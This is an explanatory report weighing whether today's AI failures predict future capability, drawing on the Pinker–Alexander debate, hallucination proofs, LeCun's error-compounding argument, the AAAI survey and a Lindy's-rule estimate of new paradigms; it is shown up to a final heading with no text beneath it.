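# Do the present shortcomings of AI systems tell us what future systems will do?

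## What is the dispute about?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write working software and solve hard math problems, but they also make mistakes that a child would not. People disagree about what these mistakes mean. Some take them as a sign that the method used to build the models has limits, and conclude that fears about AI far more capable than any person are misplaced. Others reply that today's failures are weak evidence about future systems, and that the growth in capability, the money spent and developers' stated aims are better guides.

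### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026 two well-known writers argued about this question in public. Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who had expressed scepticism about AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast with two endings, in one of which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that staged debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth, and made his case in writing instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter, and on 23 November Pinker responded at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

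Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence picture intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to a machine that knows everything. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker instead describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. On this view, "more intelligent" means little unless we specify the problem.

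Alexander deliberately avoids philosophy in his reply and uses "intelligent" in its ordinary sense. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and the series will at some point surpass humans (the numbers mark successive generations of OpenAI's GPT models). He grants that improvement will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect it to do so at any particular level, such as just below the human one. He also grants that AI systems are uneven and will for a while beat people at many things and lose at others. If the systems keep improving, though, they should overtake people even at the things they had been worse at. He borrows a joke from Garfinkel and colleagues, who in 2017 published a mock proof that no machine can be larger than a human because "large" is ambiguous, as a snake is long but thin. Despite that ambiguity, a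 cruise ship is larger than a human.

Alexander also cites data, saying that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one statistical factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores on subjects from grammar to software engineering. Models that do well on one subject tend to do well on the others.

This only partly answers Pinker's argument. In 2022 he had already accepted that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he compared the common factor to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how cars move. A single factor in the scores is therefore compatible with an underlying mechanism. The number may still be enough for a forecast, because somebody who has watched horsepower climb for decades can expect a stronger engine next year without understanding combustion. But it does not guarantee that every task depends on the same factor.

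Pinker and Alexander also have different machines in mind. Pinker argues that a machine would have to learn about the world by observation and experiment, which is a good objection to an omniscient machine. Alexander's argument requires only a machine that outdoes people, and people have to learn that way too.

### The earlier rounds

Alexander accuses Pinker of making the same wrong guess about each generation of AI models. He dates the first instance to 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and the latest to 2023, when models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. He quotes Pinker as writing in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

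*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is a blog post by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who was about to spend a year at OpenAI. It contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response and Pinker's rejoinder. Scaling means making the same kind of model larger and training it on more data. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, had been collecting GPT-3's blunders, and Pinker and Aaronson debated whether bigger models would stop making them. "Perhaps, though I doubt it," Pinker wrote. He argued that enormous training sets could at best make up for the lack of a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they behave.

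So Alexander is right about the direction of Pinker's guess. But his summary, that Pinker seems to have found further improvement implausible at every stage, is too strong for 2022. In the same essay Pinker predicted "better and better gadgets" and admitted that the new networks had refuted his intuitions. Much of the essay was about whether GPT-3 works the way a human mind does, and its blunders are good evidence on that question. So is the amount of text it was trained on. Pinker's figure is half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child gets pretty good at language after three years. A later model could avoid the blunders and still not work the way a human mind does.

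Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead: an AI that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If thousands of sped-up copies of other great minds joined it, they would become the main intellectual force on earth, whatever we called them.

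Pinker had two objections to the speed-up. The first was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a constant speed-up hardly matters. (If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, thinking a thousand times faster adds only about ten units, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.) The second was that experiments would still run at the speed of the physical world. Aaronson answered in the comments that the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's knack for finding shortcuts through the possible theories, and that the speed-up is in addition to that. That seems right. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, and Aaronson had half conceded it by noting that his Einstein would face excruciating waits for results. But it only limits how fast such a machine would change science, and gives no reason to think the machine impossible.

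Neither side has a good record of prediction. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces a comment in which Aaronson says he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought it might take centuries or millennia to work out what to do with all the computing power. Pinker conceded in his September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家.

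### How developers build and measure language models

Early AI researchers hoped to describe human thought precisely enough to write it into a machine as rules. The approach that won uses neural networks and does not require anyone to understand how the brain works, as the writer Robert Wright explained to Yascha Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*. A basic method of building AI is called a paradigm. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is one paradigm, and the language model is a narrower one within it.

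A neural network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed in one stretch at a time. The network computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "three" and the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text. Nobody enters a rule for addition, so the network has to learn from examples whatever it needs to predict "three" in a sentence about two things and one more.

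The resulting model continues text, which is not yet very useful. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions. They also give it problems with checkable answers and reinforce correct attempts. Much of the recent improvement comes from step-by-step reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can do far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Many models can also use tools, for example to run code or search the web.

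Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that it equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

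Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Alexander likens to an IQ score for AI, combines many benchmarks. A benchmark is meant to measure capability, which is what a system can do under a good set-up and when it tries. It can understate capability if the set-up is poor, or overstate it if test questions have leaked into the training text. In this report, a shortcoming is a task that present systems fail at or do too unreliably to be trusted with.

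The terms for the far end of the scale are vaguer. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* adds that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, and objects that a thing's economic value changes with demand even when the thing itself doesn't. Others, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. A system could meet one of these definitions but not another.

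Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person at nearly all cognitive work. The journalist Jesse Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the term has no precise definition. Pinker complained in 2022 that most accounts of AGI are either circular ("smarter than humans in every way", with "smarter" left undefined) or mystical. The definitions above are not mystical, since each describes something one could in principle observe.

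### Four things "cannot" can mean

The sentence "AI cannot do X" can mean any of four things, which need very different evidence. An example of X is answering one of Marcus's test questions: if somebody puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, how many trophies are there? According to Alexander, GPT-3 could not solve problems like this one.

"GPT-3 cannot do it" is a claim about a single model. One wrong answer does not establish it, because a model's answers vary from run to run and with the wording of the question. A fair tester would repeat the question with different objects and numbers, and try prompts that might help, such as ones that include a few worked examples or tell the model to write out the steps. If the model fails in all of these tests, it probably lacks the capability.

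To show that no present model can do a task, researchers need to run the same test on every developer's strongest systems, with the tools those systems normally have. One success refutes the claim, and any new model might succeed, so the claim should include a date.

"Language models cannot do it, however large" is a forecast about all language models, including ones that nobody has built, so examples of failure are not enough to support it. Supporting it also requires a reason why the method must fail, and the results we would expect if that reason were correct, such as scores that stay flat as training compute grows, or right answers to familiar wordings and nonsense in response to new ones. Pinker, following Marcus and Davis, gave the reason that language models lack a world model. Alexander reports that GPT-4 could do the sum, which is evidence against the forecast for this task, though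 not for every task that needs a world model.

It can also be unclear whether a paradigm has succeeded, for example when a language model uses a calculator to do a sum. Pinker's 2022 essay contrasted scaling with the addition of other mechanisms, such as a knowledge database, and a sceptic could count the calculator as either. Whoever makes the forecast therefore has to say beforehand which additions count as part of the paradigm. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called his earlier critique of AI *What Computers Can't Do*. The psychologist Edward Wasserman, in Nautilus' *The Evolutionary Arc From Pigeon Brains to Machine Consciousness*, blames the failures of that period on the practice of programming computers with rules. If he is right, those failures were evidence against rule-based programming, and did not support the title's broader claim about computers in general.

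A pocket calculator can add, so it is absurd to claim that no machine can count trophies. For harder tasks, the claim would need a principle that rules out every possible device but not the brain. Aaronson uses his Einstein example to argue against any such principle, since if thinking is computation, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain could do what the brain does. Pinker does not claim that no machine could do these tasks. He wrote in 2022 that an artificial system can match or exceed a natural one while working in a different way. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), does make an argument about computers in general, but it concerns whether they have minds and a point of view, which a machine does not need to count trophies.

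### Three questions and four kinds of evidence

The dispute is about whether AI capability will grow, how fast, and whether that growth is dangerous. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people often argue as if it did. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has suggested that we may already have something like AGI, but he told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took part in the email discussions behind the 2022 debate. According to Aaronson, he was struck more by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but was still terrified of its successors.

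The question of whether AGI will arrive is easy to confuse with the question of how soon. According to the dialogue *Will scaling work?*, from Dwarkesh Patel's blog, there is reason to expect AI that automates most cognitive labour by 2040 or much sooner if scaling keeps working, but AGI looks much further off if it doesn't. A dead end for language models would therefore delay AGI, and other methods would remain to be tried.

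Pinker and Alexander disagree most about danger. Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes in a satirical review of the quarrel, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. IT之家 lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) as dangers that Pinker does take seriously. These views about danger depend little on whether a model can count trophies. In his statement in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker describes the reasoning of people who fear extinction as a chain of dubious assumptions. Someone could fully accept that criticism and still expect AI to progress rapidly.

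Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. One is the shortcomings of present systems, which sceptics usually cite, often with a warning against the first-step fallacy, the habit of taking early progress as proof that the same path leads to the goal. Another is trends in capability over successive systems, measured by benchmark scores or by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

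Funding matters because improvement costs money. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Notes from the Circus quotes this formula to dispute that intelligence is a quantity at all. If the formula is right, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. For example, if the first step takes ten times the original amount, the second takes a hundred times that amount.

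The last kind is developers' intent, the declared aim of AI companies to build systems that match or exceed people. OpenAI expresses this aim in its charter's definition of AGI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports a hostile description of the same aim from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026. He said that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

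## Why might a present failure be evidence about the future?

Drawing a conclusion about future systems from a language model's mistake today requires a further premise, and people supply very different ones. Some assume that future systems will fail as present ones do. Others point out that a failure has persisted as models have grown over the years, or explain why the method is bound to produce it. The most far-reaching claim is that this whole line of research won't lead to general intelligence, however well it goes.

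### It fails now, so it will fail soon

Few people state the argument this bluntly, but they often rely on it to decide what is urgent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025), a think-tank commentary, accepts that superintelligent AI would be extremely risky but still treats the problem as a low priority. One reason it gives is that there was "not a shred of evidence" that the "glitchy AI agents" of the day were close to matching an ordinary human technician at AI research, which left "plenty of time" to prepare.

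If a model fails at a task today, it is safe to infer that it will still fail in a few days, because the model will be the same. But developers release improved versions every few months, so whether the failure will last for years depends on how fast the models improve. A list of present failures doesn't measure that rate.

The standard reply is that the same reasoning, applied at any earlier date, would have ruled out much of what models now do routinely. This counts against inferring future failure from present failure without further support, but it doesn't show that every failure will be overcome. An argument from present failures also goes out of date as newer systems replace the ones it describes. The agents of July 2025 are a poor guide to what agents can do now, let alone what they will be able to do in 2030.

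### It still fails after years of growth

Brookings also offers evidence of a slowdown, which is a better argument. It says that by 2024 the industry had apparently recognised that adding more data, parameters and training compute was bringing smaller and smaller gains. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, still made up answers about 37% of the time, and the company's newest reasoning models made things up more often than their predecessors.

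The 37% failure rate is less serious than it looks, because GPT-4o's rate the year before was nearly 60%, so more than a third of the errors had gone. The reasoning models are better evidence of stagnation, since their failure rate rose while they improved at math and code.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, uses more recent material to argue for stagnation in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing research problems, but says their strange failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". A model can answer a question perfectly and then answer it badly when it is reworded. She also describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to primary-school math problems.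 In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when such remarks were added.

Mitchell can also cite one of the leading promoters of scaling. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in autumn 2025 that the models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental.

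The strength of this argument depends on whether "have not gone away" refers to the kind of failure or to its frequency. A kind of failure can persist for years while its frequency halves every few months, in which case the problem is disappearing. To show stagnation, a researcher would have to give the same test to successive models and find no improvement. Mitchell's examples mostly show that the kind of failure persists. She does have good reason to distrust rising scores, because test questions leak into the training text. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems from before its training data ended and much worse on later ones.

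Even if a failure persists as models get larger, another kind of change may fix it, since developers change more than the size of their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. The models miscount because they receive the word as a few tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets the correct answer of one.

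So a sceptic may well have been right that making language models bigger would not teach them to count letters, but wrong that they would never do it. In much of the dispute about stagnation, sceptics make a claim about scale and their readers take it as a claim about AI in general.

### It fails because of how it works

A mechanism can support a forecast about future models if it describes them correctly and limits something that matters.

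One present failure that might be evidence about the future is that language models stop learning when their training ends. A model can use new information from a user while that information remains in the text being processed, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters as the last. Human employees, by contrast, get better at their jobs over months. Brookings lists continual learning among the widely understood limitations of current models, together with long-term planning, memory and causal reasoning.

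A larger model's parameters are still frozen after training, which is a good argument against relying on scaling alone. But developers choose to freeze them and could resume training at any time. They hold back partly because training a network on new material tends to damage what it already does well. They can still let a model keep notes and look things up, and they train a new model every few months. Whether notes can replace practice is an open question. A diary would help a person who cannot form new memories keep appointments more than it would help them learn the violin.

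Another candidate is the missing world model, which was Pinker's reason for doubt in 2022. The Yale Review quotes an essay from the same year in which Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." Mitchell's version is that people look for information, interfere with the world to see what happens and have bodies with needs, while a language model passively predicts the next token.

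Sutskever has given the best reply. He argues that to predict the next word very well, a network has to learn about whatever the words describe. If a detective story breaks off just before the inspector names the murderer, knowing English is enough to predict that a name comes next, but predicting the right name requires some grasp of motives and alibis. We need experiments to find out how far present models have got with this, and the kiwi problem is one such experiment. Mitchell concludes cautiously that whatever world models these systems have, they are not like ours. That is a much weaker claim than LeCun and Browning's "never", and a world model unlike ours might still be good enough for most purposes.

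The phrase "on language alone" is also out of date. Developers now train many of their models on images as well as text, reinforce correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, and pay thousands of people to rate responses. Mitchell herself says that the products are no longer simply language models. LeCun and Browning may be entirely right about a system trained on language alone without having said much about the systems now on sale.

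### Proofs that some false statements are unavoidable

The most rigorous arguments from mechanism concern hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Two groups of researchers have proved that some errors of this sort are unavoidable. Journalists and bloggers often cite such proofs as evidence of a permanent defect, but what the proofs show depends on their assumptions.

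*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Suppose we have a list of models, h<sub>0</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a list of all possible questions, s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on. We define the correct answer to s<sub>0</sub> as anything other than what h<sub>0</sub> answers, the correct answer to s<sub>1</sub> as anything other than what h<sub>1</sub> answers, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If we instead make the correct answer to each question s<sub>n</sub> differ from the answers of all the models from h<sub>0</sub> through h<sub>n</sub>, every model is wrong infinitely often.

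The proof is valid, and it applies to any "model", meaning any computer program that always produces an answer, whatever its design or training data. Each question has exactly one correct answer, and a model counts as hallucinating if it gets even one question wrong. But the correct answers come from an artificial function built to contradict the models on the list. The proof gives no reason to think that the facts of chemistry or tax law contradict models in this way.

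The theorem holds for every possible program, so it gives no reason to expect future programs to stay below the human level. It would apply to a superintelligent program just as it applied to GPT-3. It would also apply to people, if a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never fail. Suppose half of all prompts are one word long, a quarter two words, an eighth three words, and so on. A model that gets every prompt of more than 20 words wrong fails on infinitely many possible prompts, but on only about one in a million of those people send. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data the probability of error can come as close to zero as we like. But they assume nothing about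 the structure of language or of the truth, so we can't count on a model to work out answers to questions it has not met, and "enough" data could mean examples of nearly everything users are likely to ask. Their theorem is therefore about as poor a guide to practice as the theorem that models must fail on infinitely many questions.

Kalai and colleagues stay much closer to how developers really train models. They begin with the base model, which is the network after it has learned to predict text and before any further training. Their idea is that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random plausible errors. Sort the pile by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

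error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ.

For birthdays the division gives a very small number, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she says 30%. The ordinary training penalty pushes base models towards calibration, so δ is also small for them. Because both terms are small, a base model that can't tell true statements of a certain kind from false ones will make errors of that kind when it writes.

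No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. We can estimate how many facts are missing from the share that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This proof doesn't rule out models that never hallucinate, as Kalai and colleagues explain under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". A program that answers some questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The proof doesn't cover this program, which isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense and doesn't need to be. Developers can likewise train a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think developers haven't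 done so more thoroughly because of how the field evaluates models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure can expect a higher score than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

Kalai and his three co-authors propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 50% sure would then lose four points on average by answering (half a point gained, four and a half lost), so it should abstain. The claim that this would work in practice is a forecast, not part of their theorem. Kalai and two of the co-authors work at OpenAI, so they are likely to be hopeful about it.

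Even if the remedy failed, the theorem would set a rather narrow limit. A machine could be as ignorant of strangers' birthdays as people are and still be very good at designing chips. An inability to tell when it is guessing would hold it back, because somebody would then have to check all its work.

### Errors that add up

LeCun has a different argument from mechanism, which he has made in talks. A language model writes one token after another. If each has some chance of taking the answer off course, and there is no way back, then a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. With an error probability of e per step, the probability of getting through n steps is

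(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

A model with a 1% chance of failing at each step gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Since the work of a scientist or a manager involves many thousands of steps, this looks like a serious obstacle for any system that isn't close to perfect.

The formula is correct under three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and a single error is fatal. The last assumption is false for a lot of work. People finish long projects despite making frequent mistakes, because they notice and fix many of them.

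Suppose a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps, and the model redoes any step that fails the check. The share of steps that stay wrong falls from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand. The model then completes 100 steps without an error 90% of the time, and 1,000 steps 36% of the time. If the check catches 99 out of a hundred wrong steps, the success rate for 1,000 steps rises to 90%. Each tenfold cut in the share of wrong steps the check misses lets the model complete roughly ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

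This calculation also has a weakness, because it assumes that the check is independent of the error. A model that takes a wrong step because of a false belief will probably approve that step when it checks its work. External checks, such as running a program to see whether it crashes, are better because the result doesn't depend on what the model believed. So LeCun's argument is strongest for work such as business strategy, where nothing resembling a test exists and mistakes may not show for two years.

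A lower error rate also helps a model that never checks its work. On LeCun's assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, or 69 steps at 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles this number, so the formula sets no fixed limit on task length. It does imply that success in short demonstrations is weak evidence of success on long tasks.

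The letter-counting example fits badly with the idea that longer answers are worse. DeepSeek-V3 answered in a word or two and was wrong. R1 wrote a chain of reasoning whose length Kalai and colleagues give as 377, presumably in tokens. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, R1 would have succeeded about 2% of the time. In fact it counts reliably, because the extra steps let it do what it couldn't do in one go. Kalai and colleagues also remark that "any human speaker" produces one word at a time, as these models do.

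### The first-step fallacy

Even if every failure discussed so far were fixed, a sceptic could still say that this was progress only towards better language models. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made this kind of objection in the 1960s, when early successes had made AI researchers very optimistic. He said they had committed the first-step fallacy, which is to assume that the last step will be like the first. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the objection in 2012, using the example of a man who climbs a hill and thinks he will reach the sky if he keeps going. Dreyfus went further than the fallacy requires, because he saw no reason to believe that AI was possible at all, and if it isn't, nobody can be getting closer to it.

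Mitchell revived the charge in 2021, and in an essay in The Yale Review she recalls some confident forecasts that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists, since deep learning would outdo them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell thinks forecasters go wrong because they look at tasks, such as classifying an image, while a job consists of many tasks that depend on one another and keep changing. She quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles complex professional work.

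In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from their online course on chatbots, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West make fun of people who admit that language models can't do math or write good scientific papers, "but they will only get better". They expect several limits on progress. Rare events will be missing from the training data, as in the case of a self-driving car that hits an overturned truck because it has never encountered one. The supply of human writing will run out. And as the internet fills up with machine-written text, new models will learn from the output of old ones and get worse, like a photocopy of a photocopy. Researchers call this last effect model collapse. In experiments with handwritten digits, the digits are blurred and look much alike after some tens of rounds.

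The first example, math, turned out to be the subject in which models improved most conspicuously. The argument about data is more serious, but its weakness is that developers don't have to train on whatever they find. They can filter the text, and where a computer can check an answer, they can have a model produce a million solutions and keep the correct ones, which adds information that the model's raw output did not contain. Checking answers this way works for math and code but is much harder for history or medicine, so running out of human text could make models' abilities more uneven without stopping their progress.

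Bergstrom and West also use the term more broadly than Bar-Hillel did. They define the fallacy as thinking that large recent progress makes even greater progress in the near future inevitable. That is certainly a fallacy, but expecting more progress without calling it inevitable is ordinary extrapolation, which is sometimes right. Bar-Hillel's version is about a last step that differs in kind from the earlier ones, so a critic who applies it has to say what that step is. Dreyfus's hill analogy is convincing because we already know that climbing a hill won't get us to the sky. Nobody knows whether language models will similarly fall short of general intelligence, and the analogy can't show that they will. Pointing out the fallacy also doesn't establish how likely later success is.

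### What the AAAI asked 475 researchers

Sceptics often cite a survey to support the wrong-path argument. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, published a report on the future of AI research. According to Brookings, 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence.

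The question covered "current AI approaches", which include more than language models, so the answer is in one way more sceptical than people usually make it sound. But the question was about scaling those approaches up, and it set no date. A researcher who expects AGI in 2032 from a language model combined with two new ideas should have answered "unlikely". Francesca Rossi, the IBM researcher who led the study, holds a similar view. She told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that models "need to truly understand, not just predict", and she thinks AGI, if it ever comes, will combine neural networks with structured reasoning. Her evidence was that models which solve Olympiad problems still fail at simple arithmetic.

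According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the survey's participants were academics and 53% came from North America. The report took shape between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the answers predate most of the progress with reasoning models. Participants also chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about. In its chapter on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment), AAAI (2025) reports that 31% of participants answered the questions on that topic and warns that they were self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is based on about 150 people. It would still be a clear majority of those who answered, but they would be people with a special interest in the subject rather than a sample of the profession.

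The same chapter on embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents that act in the physical world at the human level or beyond. Some academics disagree with the majority. Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, reports that four scholars there, from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. Her article mentions a test in which people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since most of the 475 probably had in mind a system that can do nearly all cognitive work.

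### How soon could a new paradigm come?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI must be far off if language models are the wrong path and AGI needs a new paradigm. He first asks how much would have to be new. On his account, LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, and Marcus wants to combine what deep learning has taught us with something else, so neither proposes starting from nothing.

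Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's rule, by which we should expect a process to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the process at a random moment of its life. Call its age a and its total lifetime T. If the moment is random, then a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The process ends within a further time t if T is at most a + t, which is the same as saying that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The probability of that is 1 − a/(a + t), or

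t/(a + t).

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so by 2026 the field had gone nine years without an advance of that size. The chance of one within three more years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, and the chance within nine more years is 50%. There is a one-in-four chance that the wait exceeds 27 years and a one-in-twenty chance that it exceeds 171. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He notes that people who expect AGI from language models alone are predicting it in about three to five years anyway.

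So the argument shows that even someone who is sure a new paradigm is necessary can't assume AGI is far off. It is less reliable for estimating dates, because Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to current models that could serve as the starting point, and the formula gives a different answer for each.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Wait until the chance is 25% |
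|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 60% | 8 months |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 43% | 16 months |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 25% | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16% | 5 years |
| Neural networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 5% | 20 years |

Which row applies depends on how big the missing idea is, and the sceptics and their opponents disagree about that. LeCun's diagnosis fits the row for the transformer. Marcus's fits the row for deep learning or one further down, and somebody who agrees with Dreyfus would want a row for the whole field since the 1950s. The list probably makes recent advances look more frequent than they were, because we remember small steps from 2022 better than small steps from 1975.

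Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. If ideas come from researchers, we should perhaps count researcher-years, and far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that their number has doubled every three years and will keep doing so. Then the 25% point arrives after 13 months instead of three years. Alexander mentions the growth in researchers and expects faster progress than Lindy's rule implies. But he also says that good ideas usually get harder to find at about the rate at which fields grow, so the two effects cancel. If they cancel here too, calendar years are the right unit and there is no speed-up.

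A larger gap is that the formula gives the chance of any advance as important as the transformer, which might not be the advance AGI needs. Assuming that the next big idea will be the last one required repeats Bar-Hillel's fallacy with a later paradigm. If we give that advance even odds of being the one AGI needs, the 25% chance within three years falls to 12.5%.

Finally, an invention takes time to have its effect. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander answers that companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done, so whoever finds a better method in 2030 can immediately run it on computers large enough to train a network the size of a human brain. If he is wrong and the next invention also takes five years, his 25% point moves from 2029 to 2034.

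He is probably right about the computers, at least if the new method runs well on the chips that companies have bought for the old one, but he may be wrong about the data. Brookings reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), expect major progress towards general intelligence only from data that an AI generates by interacting with its environment. In 2025, the collection of such data from the real world was only just beginning. LeCun and Browning also want machines to learn directly from the world. If they are right about what is missing, the new paradigm would start with plenty of computing power but little training data, and robots can gather more only as fast as the physical world allows. Simulated worlds would be quicker, but AAAI lists as an open question whether they can be realistic enough for most of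 the training.

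## What became of the tasks language models were said to be unable to do?

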